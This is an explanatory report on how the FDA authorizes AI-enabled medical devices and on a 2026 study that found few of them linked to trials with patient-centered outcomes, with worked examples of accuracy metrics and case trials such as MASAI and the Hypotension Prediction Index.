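# Diagnostic accuracy and patient benefit in FDA-authorized AI medical devices

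## What must an AI medical device show before the FDA authorizes it?

An AI-enabled medical device is a medical product, often software alone, that uses machine learning. Its makers fit a statistical model to many past examples, such as X-rays that doctors have labeled, and the model then processes new ones. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, to sell most of these products. The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, and most research on how well companies have tested medical AI starts from that list.

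Companies usually show the FDA how accurate their software is, meaning how often it agrees with expert readers or with a confirmed diagnosis. The FDA seldom requires them to show that patients live longer or have fewer strokes because their doctors use the software. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only three of the 1,357 devices to a trial whose main measure was patients' health.

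### The devices and the list

Most of the devices work on medical images. Some flag a suspicious spot on a mammogram or a polyp in the live video of a colonoscopy. Others take measurements, such as the volume of a heart chamber. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorizations in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* and found that this kind of quantitative image analysis was the most common use of AI, though its share had recently declined. Triage software sorts a radiologist's queue so that a scan with a likely brain bleed comes up first. Reconstruction software runs inside the scanner and turns noisy raw signals into a cleaner picture, but does not identify disease. A smaller group of devices guides treatment, such as navigation systems for surgeons. Devices outside imaging include programs that read heart tracings, home tests for sleep apnea and tools that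 analyze lung sounds.

The version of the list that the FDA posted on September 4, 2026 has 1,614 entries. Alshahrani (2026) analyzed all of them in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The oldest dates from September 1995 and the newest from June 2026, and annual authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Each entry is one marketing authorization, so a product appears again when its maker gets a new version authorized. When Alshahrani merged the versions, 1,195 distinct devices remained. Any percentage of "all AI devices" therefore depends on whether the total counts authorizations or distinct devices.

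The list is also incomplete. The FDA finds devices for it mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms (FDA, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*), so it can miss a device whose summary lacks those terms. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI or a large language model.

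Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 entries (76%), followed by cardiovascular devices with 154. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, list three common explanations: radiology departments went digital early, so developers had large sets of labeled images to train on; classifying an image is a well-defined task; and companies that already made scanners could add AI software to hardware they were selling anyway. Alshahrani's figures fit the last explanation. About a quarter of all entries are imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, and seven large manufacturers account for 72% of these. Radiology's share peaked at 86% in 2020–2022 and has since fallen to 77%, although the number of radiology devices keeps growing. The "radiology" label is a little misleading because it records which FDA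 panel led the review. Emergency physicians or neurologists, for example, may act on a "radiology" device that looks for strokes.

### Three routes to the market

A company can bring a device to market by one of three main routes, depending on how risky the device is and whether anything like it is already on sale. The most common is the 510(k), which accounts for 1,553 of the 1,614 entries (96%). For a 510(k), the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, meaning one already legally on the market.

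To be substantially equivalent under the law, a new device must have the same intended use and technological characteristics as the predicate. If the technological characteristics differ, the company must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The company does not have to run a new clinical trial, as Mesko notes, though the FDA can ask for clinical data when laboratory tests leave questions unanswered.

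A company can request a De Novo classification for a new kind of device that has low or moderate risk and no predicate. The company then has to show, without relying on a comparison to another device, that its device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new regulatory category, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. The list has only 40 De Novo entries, but Alshahrani found that 22 of them opened product codes under which the FDA later cleared 181 other devices through 510(k).

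Premarket approval, the strictest route, applies to high-risk devices. The manufacturer must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, which often requires clinical trials and considerable expense. For a diagnostic product, that evidence can still consist of accuracy studies, so even this route does not guarantee that a trial has measured the device's effect on patients' health. Only 21 entries came through premarket approval, four of them as supplements to earlier approvals. De Novo and premarket approval together account for 1.5% of radiology entries, compared with 11.2% of entries in all other specialties combined.

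The FDA calls a device "cleared" if it passed through 510(k) and "approved" if it passed through premarket approval. The term "authorized" covers devices that passed through any route.

### One device through a 510(k)

An imaginary company has a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax. Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it can make the lung collapse. If the program detects signs of it, it moves the X-ray to the top of the radiologist's queue. The steps below are typical of imaging software.

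The company begins by looking for a predicate. The regulatory consultant Lenz (2025) points out in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that the FDA's list is useful for this. Suppose the company chooses an earlier triage program for chest X-rays. The intended use matches if the company says that its software only reorders the queue, but saying that the software diagnoses pneumothorax would require a different predicate and probably more evidence. A company that wants authorization quickly therefore has a reason to make the narrower claim.

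Next the company gathers test material, usually stored X-rays from hospitals, that must not have been used to train the software. Several radiologists look at each X-ray and decide whether a pneumothorax is present, and their joint verdict becomes the reference standard for scoring the software. Since the condition is uncommon, the company normally includes far more positive cases than a hospital would see in an ordinary week.

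The company can then test the software in two main ways. In a software-only test, it runs the software on all the images and compares the output with the reference standard. This may be enough for a triage tool if the company also measures how fast the alert arrives. Software that marks suspicious areas for a doctor to inspect more often requires a reader study, in which a group of radiologists interpret the same stored images with and without the software's help, typically some weeks apart so that they forget the cases. A reader study is closer to practice because it includes how doctors respond to the marks. The software can't affect anyone's care in either design, because the patients in the stored images were treated long ago.

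Suppose that the software now runs in a hospital, on 1,000 patients of whom 50 have a pneumothorax, and gives these results:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose software checks X-rays from 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software correctly flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly does not flag, here 855 of 950, also 90%. A doctor looking at a flagged X-ray wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. That is the positive predictive value, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two-thirds of the flags are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

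Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. In a test set of 500 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 500 without, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 450 true cases and 50 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 90%. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had a pneumothorax, it would flag 9 true cases and 99 false ones, for a value of about 8%. So a company can report sensitivity and specificity in good faith from an enriched set of stored images, and a hospital that buys the product may still find that most alerts are wrong.

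This kind of software usually gives each patient a score and flags those who score above a threshold chosen by the company. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. In the table there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the software ranks 45,125 of them correctly. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5. Because the AUC includes thresholds that no hospital would use, it does not directly show how many patients the software will miss, or how many false alarms it will raise, at the threshold the company ships.

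Orthopaedic devices give some idea of how much testing companies do. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, Lee, Jay and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public records of 70 of them. For 48 devices, the company had tested the software on stored patient data. For 16, it reported no clinical testing and relied on technical or clinical similarity to the predicate. Only 6 had been through a trial that recruited patients for the purpose. The median test covered 208 patients, though some summaries omitted the number. Practice seems to be improving. The share of new orthopaedic devices with no clinical testing fell from about three in five in 2017–2019 to fewer than one in five in 2022–2024, and four of the six trials were for devices cleared in 2024. Orthopaedics is a small part of the FDA's list, and much of its software plans operations, so the proportions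 may well differ for other uses, such as cancer detection.

When the FDA finds the imaginary device substantially equivalent, the company may sell it, and a summary appears in the agency's public database. A typical summary names the predicate, compares the two products and gives the main test results. The FDA warns that summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, so a reader who finds no clinical study in a summary cannot be sure that the FDA saw none.

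Radiology detection, diagnosis and triage software may soon no longer need 510(k) review. The FDA's update log, *CDRH New* (2026), lists a September 16 notice on exempting it.

### How weak evidence travels

Once the FDA has cleared the pneumothorax program, another company can use it as a predicate. The chain of predicates can grow long, and two things can go wrong along it.

One problem is that accuracy can decline from one device to the next. If, hypothetically, each new device could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, then after five generations the newest device could be ten points less sensitive than the first, even though every comparison looked acceptable. The rules allow this drift, but it is not certain to happen, because newer software is often better than what it replaces and the FDA can reject an application.

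The other problem seems more serious for patients. If nobody tested whether the first triage program improved patients' health, that question stays unanswered even when a successor matches the program perfectly. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the 510(k) route lets gaps in evidence pass from device to device in this way, since many predicates lack rigorous clinical validation. Earlier work by Muehlematter and colleagues, which Alshahrani cites, showed that the chains of predicates for many AI devices lead back to products with no AI. Comparison with such a product can establish that the old and new devices serve the same purpose, but not how a trained model behaves on patients who differ from those in its training data. The older product had no such weakness to test, so that evidence has to come from the new device's own test images.

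The 510(k) can still reasonably be defended, because much of the software on the list makes small improvements to familiar functions. It would make little sense to require a survival study for a program that measures the angle of a spine slightly faster than the last one did. The FDA also says that every device on its list has gone through a focused review of overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the company's studies suited the intended use. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight was poor, but they object that doctors and patients cannot check for themselves.

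### The standard for drugs, and the three kinds of endpoint

By contrast, a company with a new drug must by law supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. This typically means large randomized trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and judge the result by a primary endpoint, the one measure they chose in advance. A manufacturer cannot win approval for a new molecule by showing that it resembles an old one. Generic drugs may rely on an earlier product's evidence, but they must contain the same active ingredient, which makes the two products much more alike than two AI models that different companies trained on different data.

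Many implants also reach the market through 510(k), and the FDA approves some drugs because they lower blood pressure or shrink tumors, before anyone has shown that patients live longer. Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast with AI devices when they write that drugs and implantable devices cannot come into use without proof of clinical impact. The actual difference is that researchers in a drug trial observe people who took the drug, while in most AI device tests they observe what the software does with stored files.

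Three kinds of endpoint recur in studies of these devices, and the pneumothorax program can illustrate each:

- A patient-centered outcome is something that matters to patients in itself. In their review, Abulibdeh and colleagues included death, major illness such as stroke or heart attack, validated measures of quality of life, daily functioning and symptoms that disrupt daily life. They also accepted hospital admission or readmission when it was the primary endpoint. For the pneumothorax program, one such outcome would be the number of patients who die or need a ventilator.
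- A process measure describes how staff deliver care. The time from X-ray to treatment is an example, and so is the number of images a radiologist gets through in an hour.
- A surrogate endpoint stands in for a patient-centered outcome because researchers expect it to predict one. The number of collapsed lungs that doctors detect would count. Abulibdeh and colleagues use the term broadly and put sensitivity, specificity, AUC and other technical measures under it as well.

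Using software's sensitivity as a surrogate is a little unusual. In drug research, a surrogate is normally something that changes in the patient's body, such as blood pressure, and researchers have sometimes checked over many trials that it tracks survival. Sensitivity is a property of the software, and it can predict better health only if a doctor acts on the result, the treatment works, and the patient would not otherwise have received it in time.

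### Software that the FDA does not review

The FDA's device rules apply only to products that legally count as devices, and Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the FDA issued on January 29, gives the agency's current interpretation of the law. This guidance is not legally binding, but it shows companies how the agency intends to act.

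Software is exempt from device status only if it meets all four of the following conditions. It must not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines. It must give its recommendations to a health professional, because software that advises patients is still a device. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

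The condition about images keeps nearly all radiology AI under FDA review. A program that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a suggested diagnosis can avoid that review, but it is a device if it analyzes the scan itself.

The FDA also treats software as a device when it supports urgent decisions. It reasons that a doctor with minutes to act has no time to examine why the software recommends something, and that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. A program that searches patient records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then raises an alarm is therefore a device even though it does not analyze images. Software for decisions that are not urgent can also be a device if doctors cannot tell how it reached its recommendation. One of the agency's examples is a program that learned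 from 100,000 cases and suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It counts as a device because its maker does not adequately disclose which information it uses or which factors drove the recommendation.

Under the previous major version of the guidance, from September 2022, software that gave the doctor a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease, rather than a range of options, was a device. The 2026 guidance keeps this principle, but the FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion", which means that it will not enforce the device requirements, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Time-critical software still counts as a device, but the reason has changed. In 2022 the reason was that such software did more than support a recommendation, and now it is that the doctor cannot review the reasoning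 in time. The new policy first appeared on January 6, and the January 29 version only removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

In the FDA's own examples, a program can now predict a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review. It needs review if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours or uses genetic data with no established relevance. Another program can recommend one particular antibiotic based on symptoms and recent hospital stays without review. A third can estimate the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant without review, if doctors use the estimate for planning before the operation and it does not come from live monitoring during surgery. Hospitals can use such tools on large numbers of patients, but a count based on the 1,614 entries in the FDA's list will miss them,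 however well or badly their makers have tested them.

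## What did the August 2026 study count, and what did it find?

Abulibdeh and colleagues published their study of FDA-authorized devices in *PLOS Digital Health* on August 19, 2026. Co-author Leo Anthony Celi is an intensive-care doctor who founded the international research consortium MIT Critical Data in 2014. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026) calls him a vocal advocate for replacing the present system for bringing AI into medicine. Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue for reform in their article, a case best judged separately from the count.

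The August 2026 study describes itself as a census of evidence. It did not pool trial results or estimate how well any device works. For each device, it checked whether public records linked the device to a registered trial and, if so, examined the trial's characteristics.

### How the researchers searched

The team started from the FDA's public list and from AI Central, a catalogue run by the Data Science Institute of the American College of Radiology. They used manufacturer, device name and FDA submission number to remove duplicates, which left 1,357 devices as of December 5, 2025.

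The count is slightly less current than that date suggests. According to Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*, the FDA's update in the first week of December covered devices authorized between mid-July and the end of September. The FDA also leaves a device off the list until its public summary is available. The study therefore probably misses most devices from October and November. The study counted 1,059 radiology devices, 20 more than the FDA's list had after that update, possibly because some came from the second catalogue.

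The count of 1,357 almost certainly includes several versions of some products, as the FDA's list does. A new version has its own submission number, so the study's method of removing duplicates may not have merged it with the old one.

The search for evidence had three steps:

1. A program searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, for each device's name and manufacturer together with words for outcomes: mortality, morbidity, length of stay, readmission and complications.
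2. Another program collected trial numbers from the FDA's web pages for 510(k) summaries. These numbers come from ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry where researchers post the plan of a study, ideally before it begins.
3. The team searched PubMed for each trial number to find papers that had come out of the trial.

Reviewers then read the registry record of each linked trial and noted its size, sponsor, exclusions and endpoints. They also used any available papers or posted results.

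If the maker of the imaginary pneumothorax program had registered a study and the FDA's page listed its registration number, the second step would find it. If the maker had tested the software on stored X-rays without registering the study, the program would be counted among the devices with no linked trial, even though the FDA had seen the test. If a hospital ran its own trial after clearance, a summary written earlier could not include it, which is one reason the count may be too low.

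The search words also fit the study's definition of a patient-centered outcome rather poorly. They include length of stay, which the study normally classifies as a process measure, and leave out quality of life and daily functioning, which it counts as patient-centered.

The reviewers settled disagreements by consensus, but the team did not measure how often they disagreed because, it said, the items were mostly factual. It included endpoint classification among those items. This seems reasonable for sample size but less so for endpoints, where a reviewer may have to decide, for example, whether a heart measurement is linked closely enough to a clinical event to count. The reviewers also knew who had made each device. The final count was three, so reclassifying a single trial would change it by a third.

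### What counted as a patient-centered outcome

The study used a preset list of patient-centered outcomes, ranging from death to symptoms that disrupt daily life. It applied the list only to each trial's primary endpoint. Major illness included serious adverse events. Quality of life had to be assessed with a validated measure, such as the SF-36 or EQ-5D questionnaires. Daily functioning could mean a disability score or a return to work.

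Length of stay qualified only if the trial linked it directly to a clinical event. Physiological measurements without a similar link to clinical outcomes counted as surrogates, as did specimen collection.

The definition is strict in that it classifies a trial only by its primary endpoint. For example, if a trial of the pneumothorax program measured time to treatment as its primary endpoint and deaths as a secondary one, it would count as a process trial, even if it reported every death. The rule is reasonable because researchers who measure many things can pick out whichever result looks best, and they usually choose the size of a trial to suit the primary endpoint. But some trials outside the three may still contain information about patients' health.

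The definition is broader in another respect, since a trial qualifies by what it measured, whatever the result. A trial would count even if the device made no difference to patients. Because serious adverse events are on the list, a trial designed only to check that a device does no harm could also qualify.

### From 1,357 devices to three

| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized devices in the study | 1,357 | 100% |
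| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed paper from the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centered primary endpoint | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the drop happens at the first step, where the search found no linked trial for 1,323 devices. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, another co-author, said in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that the team expected thin evidence but "did not expect three".

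Abulibdeh and colleagues draw these figures as a funnel, which suggests that each group is part of the one above it, but they do not show that it is. The 12 devices with posted results and the 12 with papers may be the same devices or may overlap only in part. The three come from a classification of all 34 trials, and a trial could be included even if nothing from it had been published. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe three devices as "reporting patient outcomes", which implies that results exist, but they give none of those results. They say only that the three studies were of modest size and covered a limited range of places.

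Neither the article nor the coverage in AuntMinnie and elsewhere names the three trials. A supplementary spreadsheet gives the registry numbers of the linked trials. According to the study, its columns cover specialty, design, sample size, location and exclusions, but not the primary endpoint. Because the three trials remain unidentified, it is not possible to say here whether any of them found a benefit. The omission is serious, since a list of three names would have let readers check the study's most important number in a few minutes.

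The specialties of the three are also unknown. Nothing in the article suggests that they are the three radiology trials described below or the three trials of devices that guide treatment.

### What the 34 trials looked like

The chance that a device had a linked trial depended heavily on its specialty:

| Specialty | Share with a linked trial | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller specialties combined | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |
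| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |

Outside radiology, 31 of 298 devices (about 10%) had a linked trial, so the overall figure of 2.5% mostly reflects radiology devices. One likely reason for radiology's lower rate is that hospitals keep enormous archives of scans, so a company can test imaging software without recruiting anyone. A company with a new kind of heart monitor may have to record new signals from volunteers, and a study that recruits people is more likely to be registered. The study advises caution in comparing specialties because several groups contain only a few trials.

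The primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of the 34 trials, a process measure in 3, and a patient-centered outcome in 3. Twenty trials concerned diagnosis, 7 screening, 3 treatment guidance, and 4 something else. The endpoints fit these purposes, since accuracy is the natural thing to measure when a company wants to show the FDA that its software detects a disease.

Most of the trials were small. Nine had fewer than 100 participants, 16 had between 100 and 500, and 9 had more than 500. A few hundred people can be enough to estimate sensitivity if many of them have the disease, but are rarely enough to detect a difference in deaths.

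Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, one had an academic sponsor, and one was a partnership. Abulibdeh and colleagues see this as a source of bias toward favorable results, and they may well be right. But the search method would have produced a similar imbalance anyway, because the team took trial numbers from FDA pages about the companies' own applications. A search that started from university hospitals would probably have found a different mix.

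Twenty-three trials took place only in the United States, ten were international, and the location of one was unclear. The study raises this as a concern because companies use FDA authorization to help sell devices abroad, including in poorer countries whose regulators have little capacity to check them. Software that works well at a large American hospital may do worse where patients, equipment and common diseases are different.

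Only 9 of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup of patients. Five did so by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity and none by language. Without such results, readers cannot tell whether a device that performs well on average misses many cases in one group.

Almost all the trials also excluded children, and some excluded pregnant women, people with mental impairment or people who did not speak English. Some of the percentages for these exclusions are based on very few trials. Pregnancy was an exclusion in 5 of 12 cardiovascular trials (42%) and 1 of 3 radiology trials (33%). An exclusion matters most when doctors go on to use the device on the people the trial left out. The study's example is the use of heart monitors and imaging software in obstetric emergencies. Excluding children matters less if a device is only for adults, but the percentages do not separate such cases.

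### Where the wording goes further than the data

According to the abstract, 34 devices were linked to "registered prospective trials", but the study's table lists 30 of the 34 as prospective and 4 as retrospective. A prospective study recruits people and follows them over time, while a retrospective one uses existing records. The discrepancy may come from the entry rule, which required studies to be "prospectively registered" on ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers can register a study in advance and then carry it out on old records, which makes it prospectively registered but retrospective in design.

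The word "trial" can also mislead. It often suggests a randomized trial, but the registry also includes observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. According to the abstract, 62% were observational, which would be 21 of the 34, but the main table on trial design gives no count of either observational studies or randomized trials. So it isn't safe to assume that 34 devices have gone through a comparison of care with and without AI.

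AuntMinnie misreported the 62% as the share of studies that used small, homogeneous groups and frequently excluded vulnerable people. The mistake is understandable because the abstract lists all these features in one sentence.

A more important mistake is AuntMinnie's report that most devices "were not tested on patient outcomes prior to regulatory clearance". The study could not establish this, because a device with no linked trial in the places searched could still have been tested. The researchers also did not limit the search to the time before clearance, so their PubMed search could have turned up papers published years afterward.

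Other coverage contained related errors. epocrates' summary for doctors, *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), said that almost all the devices "have been validated solely on accuracy or other surrogate measures". But the team classified endpoints only for the 34 linked trials and had none to classify for the other 1,323 devices. The summary correctly warns that the count misses studies that manufacturers never disclosed. The newswire HealthDay reported the finding as the number of devices "evaluated for clinical effectiveness", which is broader than having a patient-centered primary endpoint.

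The study's wording is partly to blame for misreadings of its findings. Its title refers to devices "actually tested on patient outcomes", and the researchers write that 97.5% of devices enter use "without a single registered prospective trial". They are more careful in the limitations section, where they acknowledge that they could not read every FDA summary in full, that manufacturers may hold unpublished studies, and that they did not systematically look for unregistered studies. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) correctly makes the main point that the findings do not indicate that the remaining devices are unsafe or ineffective.

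### Why the authors think the evidence is missing

Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the incentives that companies face, together with the practical difficulty of running trials.

Their account begins with investors. A young company has to raise money periodically, and its value each time depends much more on FDA clearance than on whether its product helps patients. A large trial costs money now, may take years and could have a disappointing result. The sensible course for the maker of the pneumothorax program is to get clearance, raise the next round of funding and start selling.

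The August 2026 study argues that companies have little financial reason to run trials, because insurers cover FDA-cleared devices regardless of evidence on outcomes and a company that runs a trial may earn no more than a competitor that does not. The works the study cites for this point are mainly about medical devices and other new products in general. It gives no figures on how insurers pay for the 1,357 devices in its sample.

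The 510(k) route adds to the problem, because a company can rely on a predicate whose effect on patients' health nobody tested either. Rodrigo Gameiro, a doctor and MIT Critical Data participant, is tracing these chains of predicates back to the first device. He told Borfitz that one recent authorization led back to a device that was already on sale when the modern rules took effect in 1976 and was simply allowed by law to stay on the market.

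Even a willing company would face practical obstacles. To test whether the pneumothorax program improves health, the company would have to install the software in several hospitals, connect it to record systems that store information in different ways, train the staff and get every site to define outcomes alike. Its engineers would keep improving the software during the trial, so by the end the hospitals might have tested a version that the company no longer sold.

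All of this is plausible, but the study did not test it. It collected no data on funding, payment or the cost of trials, and it leaves the question of which barriers matter most to later research. The paper also acknowledges that, without a comparison group of devices that don't use AI, it cannot show whether the gap is particular to AI or common to medical devices.

The study's figures suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Makers of heart and brain devices also need investors and payment, yet their devices were more than thirty times as likely as radiology devices to have a linked trial. Regulation may account for part of the difference, since Alshahrani found that the De Novo and premarket approval routes were more common outside radiology. The ease of testing software on stored images probably accounts for more. Investor pressure also seems a poor explanation for the big scanner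 manufacturers, which have many products on the list and do not depend on startup funding.

An outcome trial might make little sense for some of those products. The authors did not sort all the devices by risk, or by whether the software works alone or assists a doctor. A program that cleans up a noisy scan therefore counts the same in the 1,357 as one that decides whether a patient needs a specialist. They nonetheless end by proposing three phases of testing for AI devices generally. Celi told Borfitz that the group made the proposal reluctantly, as a condition of publication, and meant it to provoke further ideas.

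## Is three the true number of devices tested on patient outcomes?

Three is probably an undercount. Abulibdeh and colleagues matched devices to trials mainly through FDA documents, which usually leave out any trial that finished after authorization or that a hospital ran without the company's help.

### How the search could miss a trial

The FDA publishes a 510(k) summary after it clears a device and does not normally add later research to it. Hospitals can seldom use a device in routine care until the FDA has cleared it, so trials that measure deaths or strokes tend to come after clearance. The method is therefore weakest at finding these trials, which matter most to the final count.

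Published papers also tend to lag behind clearance. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lin, Jain and colleagues searched two databases of medical papers for each of 691 AI devices the FDA had authorized by late July 2023. They found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 44% of the devices authorized before 2021, but for only 32% of the later ones. Older devices have had more time to attract research, though newer companies may also publish less.

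Lin and colleagues found a paper for 272 of all 691 devices (39%), accepting any paper that analyzed the device's performance. The August 2026 study counted only papers that came out of a linked trial, so its figure of 0.9% is not the share of devices with any published research.

Trials by independent academics are hard to find through FDA documents, regardless of their date. A university team that buys the software and tests it has no part in the company's application, so the company has no particular reason to list the trial's registry number.

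The count may also miss some devices that did not come through the 510(k) route. The study's program read the web pages of 510(k) summaries, but the FDA publishes separate documents for devices that came through De Novo or premarket approval. If the program skipped these documents, it missed a small group of devices whose makers are more likely to have run a clinical study.

The team also searched PubMed directly, which should have caught some later trials. But PubMed does not search the full text of papers, so the search could miss a trial if its report named the software only in the methods section. The search terms for outcomes left out daily functioning, so the search could also miss a trial that measured disability. To count, a trial had to be registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, and researchers outside the United States sometimes use other registries.

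An error in the other direction is possible, since one of the three could be a safety check and not a test of benefit.

### Transpara and the Swedish screening trial

Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, scores mammograms for signs of breast cancer. The December 2025 version of the FDA list includes Transpara 2.1.0, cleared in November 2024. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomized trial, used Transpara and found that radiologists with AI support detected more cancers with less reading work.

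Abulibdeh and colleagues cite MASAI in their introduction as an example of AI that already guides radiologists, but it is almost certainly not one of their 34 trials. MASAI took place only in Sweden, and their table of trial locations lists no trials conducted only in one country outside the United States. MASAI could be included only if it is the one trial whose location they could not determine.

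A radiologist who looked up Transpara in the study's published data would very probably not find the tool's most important trial, although co-author Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that radiologists can look up a tool there and "see exactly what public evidence stands behind it".

MASAI was on ClinicalTrials.gov, so a lack of registration did not keep it out of the count. It is less clear whether including it would have raised the count from three to four. Its primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. An interval cancer could be considered a major illness, which qualifies under the study's rules. But a woman whose cancer the software finds early also has cancer, and researchers are interested in interval cancers chiefly because they expect fewer of them to mean fewer deaths.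 For that reason, a strict reviewer would probably have classified the rate as a surrogate for deaths.

The number of FDA list entries that a single trial can support also depends on whether researchers count a trial of an old software version as evidence for a newer one. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) note in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that MASAI used version 1.7.0. Their own study used version 1.7.3, which the manufacturer says has the same algorithm. Version 2.1.0 is a later product with its own entry on the FDA list.

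The 2026 method would miss the study by Lehnen and colleagues. They followed 15,356 women at six German screening sites and had both Transpara and two radiologists read each mammogram. The primary endpoints were the cancer detection rate and the positive predictive value. Both are surrogates under the 2026 rules, so the study could have added to the 34 linked trials, if it was registered, but not to the three.

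### The Hypotension Prediction Index

During major surgery, a patient's blood pressure can fall so low that the kidneys and other organs get too little blood. The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), made by Edwards Lifesciences, analyzes the shape of the pressure wave in an artery and gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that pressure will soon fall too low. The anesthesiologist can then give fluids or drugs before the pressure drops.

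The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) shows that even the list of devices can be uncertain. The FDA cleared a version of the HPI through 510(k) in 2023, but the December 2025 list does not include that clearance, perhaps because the HPI's summary lacks the AI-related terms that the FDA searches for. The list does include two related Edwards products from 2023 and 2024, one for detecting poor blood flow and the other for managing fluids. The HPI is among the 1,357 only if an earlier version is on the list or the radiologists' catalogue includes it.

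Researchers have tested the index in several trials, but most would not qualify because they measured blood pressure. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, researchers randomly assigned 99 surgical patients to ordinary care or care guided by the index. The primary endpoint combined how far pressure fell below 65 mmHg with how long it stayed there, averaged over the operation. For example, a patient whose pressure stays at 55 mmHg for 10 minutes of a 200-minute operation scores 10 × 10 / 200 = 0.5 mmHg. The median was 0.50 mmHg with ordinary care and 0.16 mmHg with the index. However, patients in the index group spent more time with pressure that was too high.

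The protocol *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension* describes a registered two-center trial with the same kind of endpoint and 213 patients. Bao, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *AcumenTM hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, ran a multicenter trial with no comparison group, so it could not show what would have happened without the index. A pilot trial by Habicher and colleagues, summarized in *Year in Review 2025*, randomized 150 patients having lung surgery. Those in the HPI group had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure. Kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients in the HPI group and 3 of 71 who had standard care, far too few cases to establish a difference between the groups.

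One large trial used an outcome closer to patients' health. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomized patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, and analyzed 917 of them. The primary endpoint was moderate or severe kidney injury within seven days. It occurred in 28 of 459 patients (6.1%) in the index-guided group and 32 of 458 (7.0%) in the standard-care group, a risk ratio of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from preventing nearly half of these injuries to increasing them by about half. Five patients in the index-guided group and four in the standard-care group died within 30 days.

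The trial found no benefit, but the reason is hard to establish because the team did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely the anesthesiologists followed the protocol. The index may have failed to prevent low blood pressure in these hospitals, or it may have prevented it without protecting the kidneys.

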